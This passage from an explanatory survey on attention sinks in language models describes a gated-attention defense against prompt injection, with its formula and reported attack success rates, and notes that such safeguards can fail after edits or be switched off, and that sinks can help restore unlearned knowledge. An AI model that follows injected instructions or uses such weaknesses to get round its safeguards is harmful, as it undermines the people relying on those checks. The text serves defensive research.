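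A newer defense gives the sink a clearer role. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, add learned gates that control how much attention each head gives to trusted text, untrusted text and the chat template, which includes the beginning-of-sequence token. If $s_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score and $g_{ij}$ the gate setting for the two tokens' types, the new weight is

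$$\tilde\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\sigma(g_{ij})\,e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m\le i}\sigma(g_{im})\,e^{s_{im}}}.$$

Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the sink and 10% each to trusted and untrusted text. A gate that multiplies the untrusted share by 0.1 changes the shares to about 88%, 11% and 1%. Most of the freed attention goes to the sink, so the head mainly does less instead of attending more to the trusted text.

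The method trains only 46,080 numbers for Llama-3.3-70B and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. In one test with attacks trained to defeat specific models, the highest success rate fell from 99% to 1% for Llama and from 97% to 10% for GPT-OSS-20B, whose built-in learned sink gets its own gate. Their scores on a hard general-knowledge test dropped by only 1.5 and 1.1 points, respectively. The protection is weaker against attackers with access to the weights, who needed about three times as much computation to succeed half the time.

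Any of these safeguards could fail when someone later edits the model for another reason. For example, the three tokens that PrefixQuant puts before the text in LLaMA2-7B should all be spike tokens. If someone ran this prefix and the text together in a model with the patch by Yona and colleagues, the patch would take its reference value from a spike token and copy that value to every later token. This could create the false sinks that the patch is meant to prevent, even if the prefix and the patch each work alone. Cache compression or further fine-tuning could also change the attention patterns that Surgery produced, but Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of either.

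Building a safeguard on a part the model needs does not protect the safeguard from deliberate removal, because anyone with access to the code can switch off the patch and leave the real sink intact.

Attackers can also exploit a shared part such as an attention sink. Su and colleagues survey these attacks, as well as defenses that add special tokens to absorb adversarial noise. Researchers have also shown that attention sinks can offer a way to restore knowledge that a model appeared to have unlearned.

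Reading sinks without changing them avoids the risk of damaging the model. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sink scores to predict when a model's answer is false. Its detector outperformed the alternatives in 23 of 28 model-dataset combinations. But such a detector relies on the attention patterns it was trained on. Surgery left more than 96% of heads with a negative sink divergence, so a provider that used both would need to retest the detector after each fine-tuning run.
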